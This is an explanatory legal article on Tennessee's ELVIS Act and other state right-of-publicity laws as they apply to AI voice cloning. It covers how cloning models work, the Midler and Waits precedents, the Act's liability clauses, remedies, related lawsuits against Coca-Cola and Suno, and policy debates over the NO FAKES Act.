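# The ELVIS Act and state right-of-publicity law against AI voice cloning: who can sue, and whom

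## How voices are cloned and what a legal right in a voice is

The ELVIS Act (short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) is a Tennessee statute, in force since July 2024, that lets people sue over unauthorised copies of their voices. It is best known for targeting voice clones, which are synthetic speech or singing that sounds like a particular real person. The Act amends an older kind of state law, the right of publicity, which gives people control over the use, especially the commercial use, of their name, image, likeness or voice. Judges developed that right in disputes over chewing gum and television commercials, decades before software could copy a voice. How well it covers voice clones depends partly on how cloning works and who takes part in it.

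### From a short recording to new speech

A voice-cloning system is a text-to-speech program that also takes a sample of the voice to copy. Many current systems can copy a new speaker without retraining, which engineers call "zero-shot" cloning. One recent example is ZONOS3-Mini, from the San Francisco company Zyphra. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts in enough detail to trace how the system processes a recording.

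Cloning begins with a reference clip of the voice, which ranged from a second to a minute long in the system's training. A small separate network, the speaker encoder, converts the clip into a list of 192 numbers called a speaker embedding. The list captures what makes the voice recognisable as that person's and largely leaves out the words spoken. Anyone who keeps the list can generate more speech in that voice without going back to the recording.

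The user then types a text, which can include words the person never spoke. The main network uses the text and the embedding to predict a stream of audio codes, 150 for every second of speech. Each code points to one of 4,096 entries in a table of learned sound patterns. A decoder turns the codes into a sound wave.

The network learned to carry a voice over to new speech by training on 6.1 million hours of recordings. In most examples, the developers gave it a clip of a speaker and had it reproduce a different passage by the same speaker, so predicting the passage well required picking up the voice from the clip.

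Clark and colleagues also compared the system with commercial services in four languages. On clean recordings, it scored 83.1 out of 100 for similarity to the real speaker, compared with 82.9 for the cloning company ElevenLabs and 85.0 for its competitor Cartesia. On rougher, everyday recordings, it got about 5% of words wrong, compared with 3% for ElevenLabs. The similarity scores come from speaker-recognition software, not human listeners, and Zyphra used the same software to reward the model late in its training, which probably raises its scores a little. The scores still suggest that a small free model can now come close to the paid services.

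### Libraries, cloning services and downloadable models

Toolmakers, the companies and developers that make or offer voice-cloning software, supply it in three main forms. The most limited is a stored library, where the customer picks one of the company's voices and types a script. The customer cannot add a voice, so the company is responsible for whose voices are included. Two voice actors allege in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2025) that Lovo sold clones of their voices to subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

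A general-purpose cloning service copies the voice in whatever sample the customer uploads, whether it is the customer's own or a stranger's taken from a video. ElevenLabs and Cartesia both offer such cloning, and some companies, including Lovo, also offer a library of voices. The software normally runs on the company's computers, so the company can see the account, the sample and the script, and can refuse the job.

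A developer that releases a downloadable model gives up that position. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and the software needs to run, and anyone can copy them. Zyphra did this with ZONOS3-Mini. The smallest version that met its quality thresholds takes up 0.66 gigabytes, and the model can produce speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, starting in under a second. Once a user has the file, the developer cannot see what the user makes with it and has no practical way to take it back.

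### The people involved in a misuse

One scam described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) shows who is usually involved in voice cloning. A fraudster copied the voice of an attorney's son and used it to ask the father to wire $9,000 to post a bond. The son is the cloned person, the fraudster is the user of the software, and whoever made the software is the toolmaker. A phone company carried the call, but a platform such as YouTube or Spotify would have had that role if the clone had been a fake song or a political video. The father is the deceived person.

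Different misuses of a cloned voice harm different people. An unauthorised advertisement mostly harms the cloned person, who loses a fee and perhaps some public standing. A scam call mostly harms the person it deceives. The 2024 robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary harmed both Biden and the voters who heard it. The right of publicity, however, belongs to the cloned person or to someone who has acquired rights from them, so the father in the bond call cannot sue under it.

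### Where the right of publicity came from

American law first treated the unwanted use of a person's picture as a matter of privacy. In an 1890 article, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right "to be let alone", and courts and legislatures later let people sue when exposure hurt their feelings. This suited celebrities poorly, because they made their living from exposure and wanted to be paid for it.

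The problem reached a federal appeals court in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had signed contracts with baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs in selling gum. Its rival Topps knew about the contracts but used photographs of some of the same players. Topps argued that a player's only legal interest in his picture was his right of privacy, which protected his feelings and could not be transferred. Haelan, on this argument, had bought only the players' promise not to sue Haelan.

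A majority of the Second Circuit panel rejected this argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a man has a right in "the publicity value of his photograph", separate from his right of privacy, and that he can grant it exclusively to someone else. Frank called this the "right of publicity". He reasoned that prominent people would feel "sorely deprived" without advertising income, and that they could usually earn none unless they promised an advertiser that its competitors could not use their photographs.

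The right of publicity began as something a company could hold and enforce, and it addressed lost income. The U.S. Copyright Office found that most states now recognise the right, through statutes, court decisions or both, but that many of the laws still cover only commercial uses such as advertising, endorsements and merchandise. A fraudulent phone call makes money for the caller, but it is not clearly a commercial use in that sense.

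### Why copyright, defamation and fraud do not do the same work

US copyright covers recordings of singers and actors but not their voices, because it protects only original works fixed in a tangible form, such as a disc or a sound file. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), a dispute over a singer's voice in a car commercial, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, wrote that "A voice is not copyrightable." Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act also leaves people free to make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely.

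A clone's output will often be on the permitted side of that line, because the software generates a new sound wave instead of replaying the old one. Copying someone's recordings to build the clone is a separate matter. In the Lovo case, the judge dismissed most of the actors' copyright and trademark claims but let their claims under New York's law on the use of a person's voice proceed.

Defamation law protects reputation, and the claimant has to show that a false statement of fact damaged it. A voice clone that recommends a brand of crisps may do no such damage. Fraud law protects people who lost something by acting on a lie they believed. If the father in the bond call had sent the money, he could have sued the fraudster for fraud, but his son could not have, because he neither believed the lie nor lost money. Under the right of publicity, the son rather than the father may have a claim,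 and he generally need not prove that anyone was fooled. In many states, though, he would have difficulty showing a commercial use.

### Midler and Waits: from a person's voice to an imitation of it

*Haelan* concerned photographs of the actual players. A sound-alike recording is a harder case because the voice belongs to someone else. Two California cases dealt with that problem, and lawyers still cite them when a machine produces the imitation.

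In 1985 the Ford Motor Company and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, were working on nineteen television commercials set to popular songs of the 1970s. The agency tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes when it couldn't. After Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it approached Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. The agency played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". It had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Many of Hedwig's friends told her they had thought the voice was Midler's.

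The trial judge likened the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. The Ninth Circuit did find one, after Judge John Noonan rejected most of the other possible claims. Unfair competition did not apply because Midler made no commercials and therefore did not compete with the defendants. California's publicity statute lists "voice" among the things it protects, but it did not help her either. Noonan wrote, "The voice they used was Hedwig's, not hers," a reason that bears directly on cloning. He also read "likeness" in the statute to mean a visual image.

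That left California's common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. It had already protected a racing driver whose car, but not whose face, was recognisable in a cigarette commercial. Noonan thought a voice was far more personal than a car, but he limited the rule to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

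The ruling only sent the case to trial, where a jury awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency in October 1989. She had asked for $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford. The courts did not allow her punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992), the Supreme Court let the award stand in March 1992 by declining to hear the case, which is less of an endorsement than "Upholds" suggests.

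Tom Waits did better in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), a Ninth Circuit case about a 1988 radio commercial for Doritos. The agency Tracy-Locke had modelled the commercial on one of his songs, itself a parody of advertising. Waits had a gravelly voice and publicly refused to do commercials. The agency hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The producer asked him to tone down the imitation and recorded another singer as a precaution. On the day of release, a lawyer mentioned the risk of a suit. Frito-Lay heard both versions and chose Carter's, and the agency promised to cover any legal costs. More than 250 stations played the commercial.

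In 1990 a jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the misappropriation of his voice. It added $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids misleading people about who backs a product. The Ninth Circuit threw out the $100,000 because it paid Waits twice for the same harm, and upheld the rest, including his attorneys' fees. The agency's insurer was to pay about $2.5 million in all, according to Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads*.

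Both claims were strong because a famous singer who had refused to do commercials was deliberately imitated to sell a product. Most people whose voices are used in scam calls have none of these facts in their favor. Midler and Waits sued the advertiser and the agency, not the person who imitated them, so neither case settled what the supplier of an imitation is liable for. The precedents are still in use. When the Johnny Cash estate sued Coca-Cola in December 2025 under Tennessee's amended statute, *Similarities to Waits v. Frito-Lay, Midler v. Ford* (2026) raised the comparison with both cases.

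### What a claimant can ask for, and from whom

Midler and Waits each brought a civil claim, a lawsuit in which one party asks a court for a remedy against another, unlike a criminal prosecution, which the state brings. The usual remedy is actual damages, money to compensate for a loss the claimant can prove. In Midler's case, the Ninth Circuit valued what the defendants took at the price the market would have paid her to sing the commercial herself. That measure yields very little for someone whose voice has no market price. A claimant can also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, such as an order to take a recording down.

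The outcome of many cases over new technology depends on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the court to throw the claim out early because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. A claimant who survives the motion can continue the case but has not yet proved anything. The Lovo ruling was on a motion to dismiss.

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. Most state publicity statutes have no rule on it, so courts have borrowed one from the general law of civil wrongs. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, that rule requires the helper to know of the illegal acts and give substantial assistance. In a case against a toolmaker, knowledge is likely to be harder to prove than assistance. A company that runs a general-purpose cloning service may know that some customers copy voices without permission but know nothing about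 the customer who uploaded the son's voice.

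## What the ELVIS Act and other state laws provide

### The 1984 law and "Heart on My Sleeve"

Tennessee passed its first right-of-publicity statute, the Personal Rights Protection Act, in 1984. Elvis Presley had died seven years earlier, and the law was largely meant to stop people from profiting from his identity without permission. It gave every individual an inheritable property right in the use of their name, photograph or likeness. *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025) describes the statute as the main basis of the right in Tennessee for the next forty years.

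The 1984 statute did not list voice and covered only the use of someone's identity "as an item of commerce" for advertising, selling or fundraising, wording that still appears in Justia's *2019 Tennessee Code* (2019). Federal judges read it narrowly. One found a violation when a music group promoted its shows with the Beatles' likenesses. Another rejected a news anchor's claim against a gossip website because nothing linked its article about the anchor to a rise in visitors or advertising revenue. Other rulings excluded performances, sports broadcasts and creative works from the statute, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, an annotated guide to the state's law.

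In April 2023 an anonymous producer known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before Universal Music Group, the singers' record company, persuaded the main services to remove it. The song was new, so copyright in the singers' existing recordings was an awkward basis for a complaint. Tennessee's statute at the time would have been little better, since the song copied voices and was not an advertisement. Rodgers describes a similar case from early 2024, when many TikTok users mistook an AI-generated Taylor Swift and Post Malone song for a leak of the real one.

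By then Tennessee's legislators were considering a bill that Governor Bill Lee had announced on January 10, 2024. Both houses passed it unanimously. Lee signed it on March 21, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The Act, published as the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), renames the 1984 statute, adds voice to what the statute protects and creates two new grounds of liability. It keeps much of the older law, including its rules on damages.

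Rodgers lists Arkansas, California, Indiana, Nevada, New York, Oklahoma and Washington among the states that protected voices before the ELVIS Act. New York had also had a law on digital replicas of dead performers since 2021. Fowler (2025) calls the Tennessee Act a "gold standard" and the first state law focused on AI, although the Act never uses the words "artificial intelligence" and its definition of a voice is not limited to machine-generated sound.

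### Whose voice the Act protects

The Act defines a voice as a sound, in any medium, that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or "a simulation". This removes the obstacle that Bette Midler met under California's publicity statute, which did not cover an imitator's voice. In Tennessee, a clone or a human imitation can meet the definition if listeners would recognise the voice as a particular person's.

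The Act does not specify who has to recognise the voice. Rodgers argues that its plain meaning could protect almost anyone. People in Chattanooga would easily recognise David Carroll, a longtime broadcaster there, in a fake recording, even if nobody in Memphis could. Colleagues would easily recognise an office worker's voice in a clone passed around the workplace. On that reading, the son in the bond scam also had a protected voice, since the fraudster relied on the father recognising it. A stricter court could require recognition by a wider public, which would leave most private people unprotected.

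It is also unclear how close an imitation has to be. Right of Publicity Roadmap's guide concludes that the Act plainly covers clones but may not extend beyond uses that look or sound authentic. A singer who borrows Johnny Cash's phrasing without being mistaken for him may fall outside the Act.

The property right belongs to "every individual", which the statute defines as a human being, living or dead. The text does not require the person to be famous or to live in Tennessee. The emphasis was different in 1984, when a sponsor of the original bill said it was for people who use their names commercially, such as entertainers and athletes. In 2014 a Tennessee appeals court still required a claimant to show "value in associating an item of commerce with his identity". The 2024 Act deleted the phrase "as an item of commerce", and Rodgers reads the deletion as extending protection to private citizens.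 That seems the better reading, although a private person who can sue may still recover very little.

### Three grounds of liability

The older statute imposed liability only for commercial use. The Act keeps that ground and adds two more, one for publishing a voice and one for supplying a tool.

| Clause of section 47-25-1105(a) | What the defendant does | Purpose | Knowledge | Likely defendant |
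|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial-use clause, (1) | Uses a name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent | Advertising, sales, fundraising or solicitation | The use must be knowing | An advertiser or its agency |
| Publication clause, (2) | Makes a voice or likeness available to the public | None required | Must know that the person did not authorise the use | Someone who uploads a fake song, or a platform that knows it is unauthorised |
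| Tool clause, (3) | Distributes software, a service or another tool, or makes it available | No commercial purpose required, but the tool's primary purpose or function must be to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness | Must know that the person did not authorise making the photograph, voice or likeness available | A company offering a voice model of one named singer |

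The commercial-use clause applies to cases like Midler's and Tom Waits's. Its wording is close to the 1984 version, with voice added. It covers only uses directed at someone other than the person imitated, as an advertisement normally is. The defendant has to use the voice knowingly but, unlike the two newer clauses, this one does not expressly require the defendant to know that consent was missing.

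The publication clause makes the larger change, because it requires no advertisement, sale or commercial motive. Someone who posts a song like "Heart on My Sleeve" for free can be liable under it. Right of Publicity Roadmap's guide calls the removal of the commercial requirement "a significant expansion" and sees the First Amendment as the only apparent limit. The clause covers a person's actual voice as well as clones, so it could apply to someone who posts a genuine recording that the speaker did not want released. It also covers anyone who "performs" a voice, which could include a tribute act on stage. The exemptions therefore largely determine how far the clause reaches.

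The statute's definitions could make voices easier to protect than faces. The statute still defines "likeness", as it did before 2024, as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes". Read literally, the publication clause would require a commercial purpose for a fake picture but not for a fake voice. Legislators may have overlooked this difference when they added voice.

The tool clause makes the supplier of a tool directly liable, so a claimant can sue over the supplier's own act of offering the tool without having to prove secondary liability for a customer's wrong. The words "primary purpose or function" and "particular, identifiable" limit the clause. An app sold as a generator of one star's voice easily meets these terms, but it is much harder to show that a general-purpose cloning service does.

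### Who can sue and how long the right lasts

The cloned person can sue. So can someone who has acquired that person's right of publicity, because the right is property that its owner can sell or license. A parent or guardian decides whether to consent on a child's behalf, and after a person dies, the executor, administrator or heirs decide.

The Act also lets a record company sue if it has a contract for a recording artist's exclusive services, or an exclusive licence to distribute recordings of the person's performances. The company can sue in its own name even if it does not own the artist's publicity rights. This helps artists who cannot afford to monitor the internet and hire lawyers.

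The rule is less clear about damages, because the damages provision refers to what "an individual" may recover and the new subsection does not specify what a label suing alone would receive or whether it must share the award. Nor does the subsection authorize the label to license the artist's voice to an AI company. The limits of a label's licensing authority have already come up in litigation. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that four musicians sued Suno, whose software generates songs from text descriptions, in August 2026. They argue that a record company's authority to license a recording does not by itself allow an AI company to use the performer's identity.

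The right lasts at least ten years after death, whether or not the person ever made money from their identity. It then continues until someone proves that the heirs or other owners have not used the identity commercially for two years. Most families never sell anything with a relative's voice on it, so their protection can end twelve years after the death.

A recording artist's heirs are in a stronger position because, under a 2024 addition, "use" includes the commercial availability of a recording in which the person's voice is readily identifiable. Keeping an old album on sale may therefore be enough to preserve the right. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns AI companies that these rights "may last forever in some cases". Johnny Cash died in 2003, so the first ten years after his death had long passed when his trust sued Coca-Cola in 2025. The trust's right depended on continued commercial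 use, and it had licensed his voice for advertisements.

Tennessee courts have also recognised a common-law right of publicity that continues after death. *The Wonder of Two* treats this right as independent of the statute. The common-law right may not help claimants much, because federal courts have held that the 1984 statute replaced it. Tennessee's highest court has not settled the question.

### Exemptions and the rule for advertising media

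The Act lists five kinds of permitted use:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of a person as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to give the false impression that it is an authentic recording in which they took part, and succeeds
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these works

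All five exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The older law exempted news, public affairs and sports without that condition. A defendant who makes a parody now has to show both that the work is a parody and that the Constitution protects it, even though the Constitution would protect it without the exemption. Wilson Sonsini expects this to increase the burden on defendants.

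The exemption for portraying someone as themselves mainly helps film-makers, such as those recreating a speech for a documentary. It covers audiovisual works as defined in federal copyright law, which requires a series of related images. A song released only as audio does not qualify, even if the singer is clearly labeled as artificial. Its maker would have to rely on another exemption, such as parody or comment.

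The statute has a separate rule for businesses that carry advertisements, including newspapers, broadcasters and billboard companies. Before 2024 these businesses and their employees were liable for someone else's unlawful advertisement only if they knew the use was unauthorised. They are now also liable if they "reasonably should have known". A radio station that runs a commercial in a famous singer's voice may have to ask about permission if the deal looks suspicious. The list of media is open-ended, so an online advertising business could argue that the rule covers it too.

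This looser standard applies to advertising. A platform that hosts a fake song may instead face a claim under the publication clause, which requires the claimant to prove actual knowledge. A detailed complaint from the singer would be one way to prove it.

### Damages, profits and criminal penalties

A successful claimant can recover actual damages, plus any profits from the unauthorised use that the damages do not already include. The full statute, as set out in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), sets no minimum award. A rule about selling seized equipment to pay a claimant mentions "statutory damages", which normally means a sum fixed by law that the claimant can recover without proving a loss of that amount, but no provision fixes such a sum.

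Tennessee's statute provides treble damages and attorney's fees only when someone knowingly violates the rights of a member of the armed forces, which can include reservists and members of the Tennessee National Guard called into active service. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide whose Tennessee chapter comes from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes treble damages more broadly, as available for any knowing violation. The statute's wording is the same in Justia's *2018 Tennessee Code* (2018), and the 2024 Act did not change it. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 47-25-1106* (2026) lists no later amendment to the section.

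Most people therefore cannot recover multiplied damages or attorney's fees under the statute. If someone clones a teacher's voice and posts a fake recording for free, the teacher may have a good claim under the publication clause, but she has lost no fee and the cloner has made no profit for her to recover. A famous singer can point to the market price of a commercial, as Midler did. The statute leaves other legal remedies available, so a claimant could also seek punitive damages under Tennessee's general law, but would have to prove serious misconduct.

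Tennessee's Preventing Deepfake Images Act, passed in 2025, lets a person shown in an intimate deepfake without valid consent claim $150,000 instead of proving actual losses, regardless of the person's market value. The claimant can also recover attorney's fees. A similar rule would make the ELVIS Act much more useful to private people.

Court orders may help claimants more than money. A court can order the defendant to stop using the voice and can have infringing material impounded or destroyed. The statute lists older items such as "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives", but it also covers any "instrumentalities" used in the violation. A claimant could argue that these include a model trained to produce one person's voice. Even if a court agreed, an order would do little about copies already on other people's computers.

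Violating the Act is also a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to eleven months and twenty-nine days in jail, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm. The criminal provision predates 2024 and punishes "unauthorized use" as defined in the liability section, which now includes all three clauses. A toolmaker could argue that offering software is not itself a use of anyone's voice. Prosecutors can bring a case even if the cloned person cannot afford to sue, but they have to decide that it is worth their time.

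### The Cash trust's suit against Coca-Cola

The first major lawsuit under the Act involved a human imitator. In August 2025 Coca-Cola began running a commercial called "Go the Distance" during college football games. The John R. Cash Revocable Trust, which controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights, sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville on November 25, 2025. The trust alleged that Coca-Cola's advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to make the song sound as much like Cash as possible. It also alleged that some viewers were confused and that Coca-Cola, which regularly pays musicians for endorsements, never asked for a licence (Music Business Worldwide, *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*).

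These facts closely resemble those in the Waits case, but Tennessee's definition of a voice made the trust's argument simpler than Waits's. The trust had to show that the voice was readily identifiable as Cash's and that Coca-Cola had knowingly used it to sell drinks, but it did not have to persuade a judge to extend the common law to imitations. The trust also brought claims under Tennessee's consumer protection statute and under the Lanham Act, which Waits had also used.

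Coca-Cola (2026) filed its answer on May 8, 2026. It admitted that someone had hired a vocalist for the commercial and that the singing voice was not Cash's, but it denied any infringement and said the song was an original composition. Its eleven defences included arguments that the trust lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim), that the First Amendment protected the commercial, that federal law overrode the state claims, and that the trust had suffered no provable injury. That last defence could have mattered even for a star like Cash because the statute sets no minimum award, although the trust could still have claimed Coca-Cola's profits.

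The court never ruled on these points. In early December 2026 the parties agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents the trust from filing it again. *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the terms were not public, including whether Coca-Cola paid anything. Despite the headline, there was no verdict. The case shows that an estate can use the Act to sue a large advertiser, but not whether the estate would have won.

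No court appears to have interpreted the Act yet. IP Law Group's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* found no judicial opinions on the Act in the law's first year. A 2026 ruling covered in Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) concerned copyright and Tennessee's consumer protection statute, not the ELVIS Act.

The next opportunity may come from Presley's own estate. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in federal court in California under the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's common-law right of publicity, and copyright law. They submitted nearly 50 recordings, which they say include a voice readily identifiable as Presley's (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Suno replied that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists or songs and that it screens uploaded audio (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate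 shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). The plaintiffs' lawyers include members of Adams and Reese, the firm that defended Coca-Cola against a claim under the same Act.

### New York, California and Illinois

New York mainly protects living people from commercial uses. Section 50 of its Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue, and it covers voice as well as name and picture. A court can order the defendant to stop and award damages, including extra damages for a knowing violation, but the section sets no minimum award. The voice actors' claims against Lovo under these sections survived the motion to dismiss. It is harder to bring a claim under them over a free fake song or a false political message, because New York courts generally do not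 treat news and creative works as trade.

New York's section 50-f applies for forty years after a person's death. It prohibits the unauthorised use in advertising and merchandise of identities that had commercial value, with a minimum award of $2,000. It also has a rule on digital replicas of deceased performers, which originally allowed some uses with a clear disclaimer. The state strengthened the section's consent requirements in December 2025.

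California's section 3344 lets living people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice on products or in advertising. The minimum award is $750, and the winning side recovers its attorney's fees, which makes the section better than Tennessee's law for someone whose voice has no market value. But the court in Midler interpreted "voice" in this section to mean the person's actual voice, so a clone's maker can argue that software-generated speech isn't covered. The common-law claim that Midler won covers imitation, but only of well-known professional singers. An amendment in force since January 2026 makes it easier to get a quick court order under section 3344.

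The 2024 changes gave dead performers more protection than living ones in one respect. Section 3344.1, which protects people with commercially valuable identities for seventy years after death, now covers digital replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings, even outside advertising. The minimum award is $10,000. If someone released a song with a cloned voice, a dead singer's heirs could therefore have a statutory claim that a living singer would lack. A companion law restricts contracts that let an employer replace a living performer's work with a digital replica, but it does not apply to a stranger who makes a clone without a contract.

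Illinois law is the closest to Tennessee's. The state's Right of Publicity Act already covered voices in commercial uses, and amendments in force since January 2025 added digital replicas. The amendments bar anyone from knowingly distributing a recording to the public with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorised replica. The replica must be convincing enough that a reasonable person would believe it is the individual's voice or likeness. A claimant can recover at least $1,000, and a court can award attorney's fees to the winning side.

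Illinois law also expressly provides that someone who materially contributes to, induces or otherwise facilitates another person's violation can be liable after gaining actual knowledge of it. The rule does not depend on a tool's primary purpose, so it could in principle apply to a general-purpose cloning service that knows a particular customer is infringing and continues to help. Tennessee's tool clause can apply before any customer does anything wrong, but it covers a narrower set of tools.

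| Law | Living people | Commercial purpose | Minimum damages | Liability for helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Yes | Only under the commercial-use clause | None | Tool clause for certain tools; no general rule |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Yes | Advertising or trade | None | No express rule |
| New York, section 50-f | No | Required for ordinary uses; separate rule for performers' digital replicas | $2,000 | No express rule |
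| California, section 3344 | Yes | Products, advertising or sales | $750 | No express rule |
| California, section 3344.1 | No | Not required for digital replicas in audiovisual works and recordings | $750, or $10,000 for those replicas | No express rule |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Yes | Not required for digital replicas | $1,000 | Yes, with actual knowledge |

A private person who cannot prove a loss would do better in Illinois than in Tennessee if the fake recording reached the public, because Illinois provides a minimum award and the person might also recover legal fees. Tennessee's main advantages are its tool clause and a definition of voice that clearly covers imitations by humans.

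The differences also complicate suits against companies that operate nationwide. The musicians' class action against Suno contains 17 counts and no copyright claim. FindLaw reports that it relies on Illinois's publicity statute, New York's statutes, California's common law and similar laws in several other states. The suit also brings claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent before a company collects "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a person by voice. Another group of musicians had already combined that law with the state's Right of Publicity Act in Loevy & Loevy's *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025). These claims concern how a company collects and uses voice data, so they do not depend only on whether a particular song sounds like the singer.

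## Three views of who should answer for a cloned voice

State laws differ on whether toolmakers, platforms or only the software's users are responsible for a voice clone, and campaigners disagree about who should be. Tennessee's legislators, record companies and performers' unions treat a voice as property and think its owner should be able to sue anyone who uses, distributes or knowingly helps to make a copy. Civil-liberties groups, some trade associations and several law professors want to punish deception and commercial exploitation but not restrict imitation or multi-purpose software. Consumer advocates focus on people who lose money to scams, and want toolmakers held responsible if they don't take reasonable precautions.

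Much of the argument since 2024 has been about the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Many supporters of the ELVIS Act also support the bill, and critics make similar objections to both.

### A voice as property

William Lamberth, the majority leader in Tennessee's House of Representatives, argued for the ELVIS bill in committee by saying that anyone who hears the first few bars of a song by Elvis, Willie Nelson or Dolly Parton knows who is singing. "Their voice is distinctive," he said, according to the Nashville Scene. "It's their art." He wanted to stop "some robot somewhere or another stealing their art" and making money from it.

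Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, also calls taking a performer's voice "a form of theft". In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee that performers build their voices through years of investment and work. Tennessee had its own economic reasons to agree. The Governor's Office credited the state's music industry with more than 61,000 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output in *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024).

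Singers also talk about control. Natalie Grant, a Christian artist, told Lamberth's committee that a fake could use her likeness against the message she had spent 25 years promoting, which she called "honestly terrifying". The country singer Martina McBride told senators that a federal right would let every person say yes or no to uses of their voice. McBride (2025) called the voice one of a person's "most personal human attributes". Ownership suits that aim because the owner of a voice could refuse a use without showing that it fooled anyone, just as a landowner can turn away a trespasser who would do no damage.

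Supporters prefer a property right to a ban on deception mainly because a cloned voice may harm a singer without deceiving anyone. A song in a cloned voice that is clearly labeled as artificial may still compete with the singer's own records. Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, accepts that the First Amendment protects speech about a person, but argues in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* (2026) that it does not protect taking someone's identity "to create a market substitute for their labor".

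Supporters also doubt that labels work. While SAG-AFTRA's members were voting on a contract with the film studios, someone circulated a deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland, who had negotiated the contract, urging them to reject it. The caption disclosed the fake in fine print, but many members missed the disclosure, and some asked him why he had turned against his own deal. Because the video deceived people, a well-drafted ban on deception might have covered it. The episode is better evidence against a rule that allows any clone with a disclaimer.

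Record companies also have reason to favour a property right because it can be licensed. In *Written Remarks for the Record* (2024), Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, called for a right that people could license on market terms, withhold, or enforce against unauthorised users. Warner was already working with YouTube and other companies on AI experiments with consenting artists, such as Sia and Charlie Puth, and with Édith Piaf's estate to recreate her voice. A ban on deception would stop some fakes, but it would not give Warner or its artists a right they could license.

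Calling the right "intellectual property" also has a legal purpose, because Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others, has an exception for intellectual property. Crabtree-Ireland told senators that courts disagree about whether the exception covers state publicity rights, and that platforms respond slowly as a result. He argued that a federal property right would give platforms a reason to act before a clone spread.

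Supporters are less united about toolmakers. The Tennessee governor's office said the old law had failed to address "personalized generative AI cloning models and services", and Kyncl wanted "meaningful consequences" for model builders that knowingly facilitate violations. Bennett emphasises that the NO FAKES Act imposes liability for using a replica, not for creating one. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), assured senators in *Statement of Mitch Glazier* (2025) that the bill targets "only malicious applications". Most of these supporters want to hold toolmakers liable if they know about violations or build products for committing them, but not every company whose software can copy a voice. That probably helps explain why OpenAI, IBM and YouTube have endorsed the bill.

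They also say the right is for everyone. When a Senate committee approved the bill in June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". Her co-sponsor Chris Coons said the right should belong equally to Taylor Swift and "an 8th grader in Wilmington", according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), a release from Blackburn's office. Glazier listed victims of "voice clone scams" among the people it would protect. Crabtree-Ireland accepts that private people and professionals would recover different amounts, but thinks the difference should not affect who is liable. None of these statements explains how the right would help someone who sent money to a fraudster.

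### Punishing misuse, not imitation or tools

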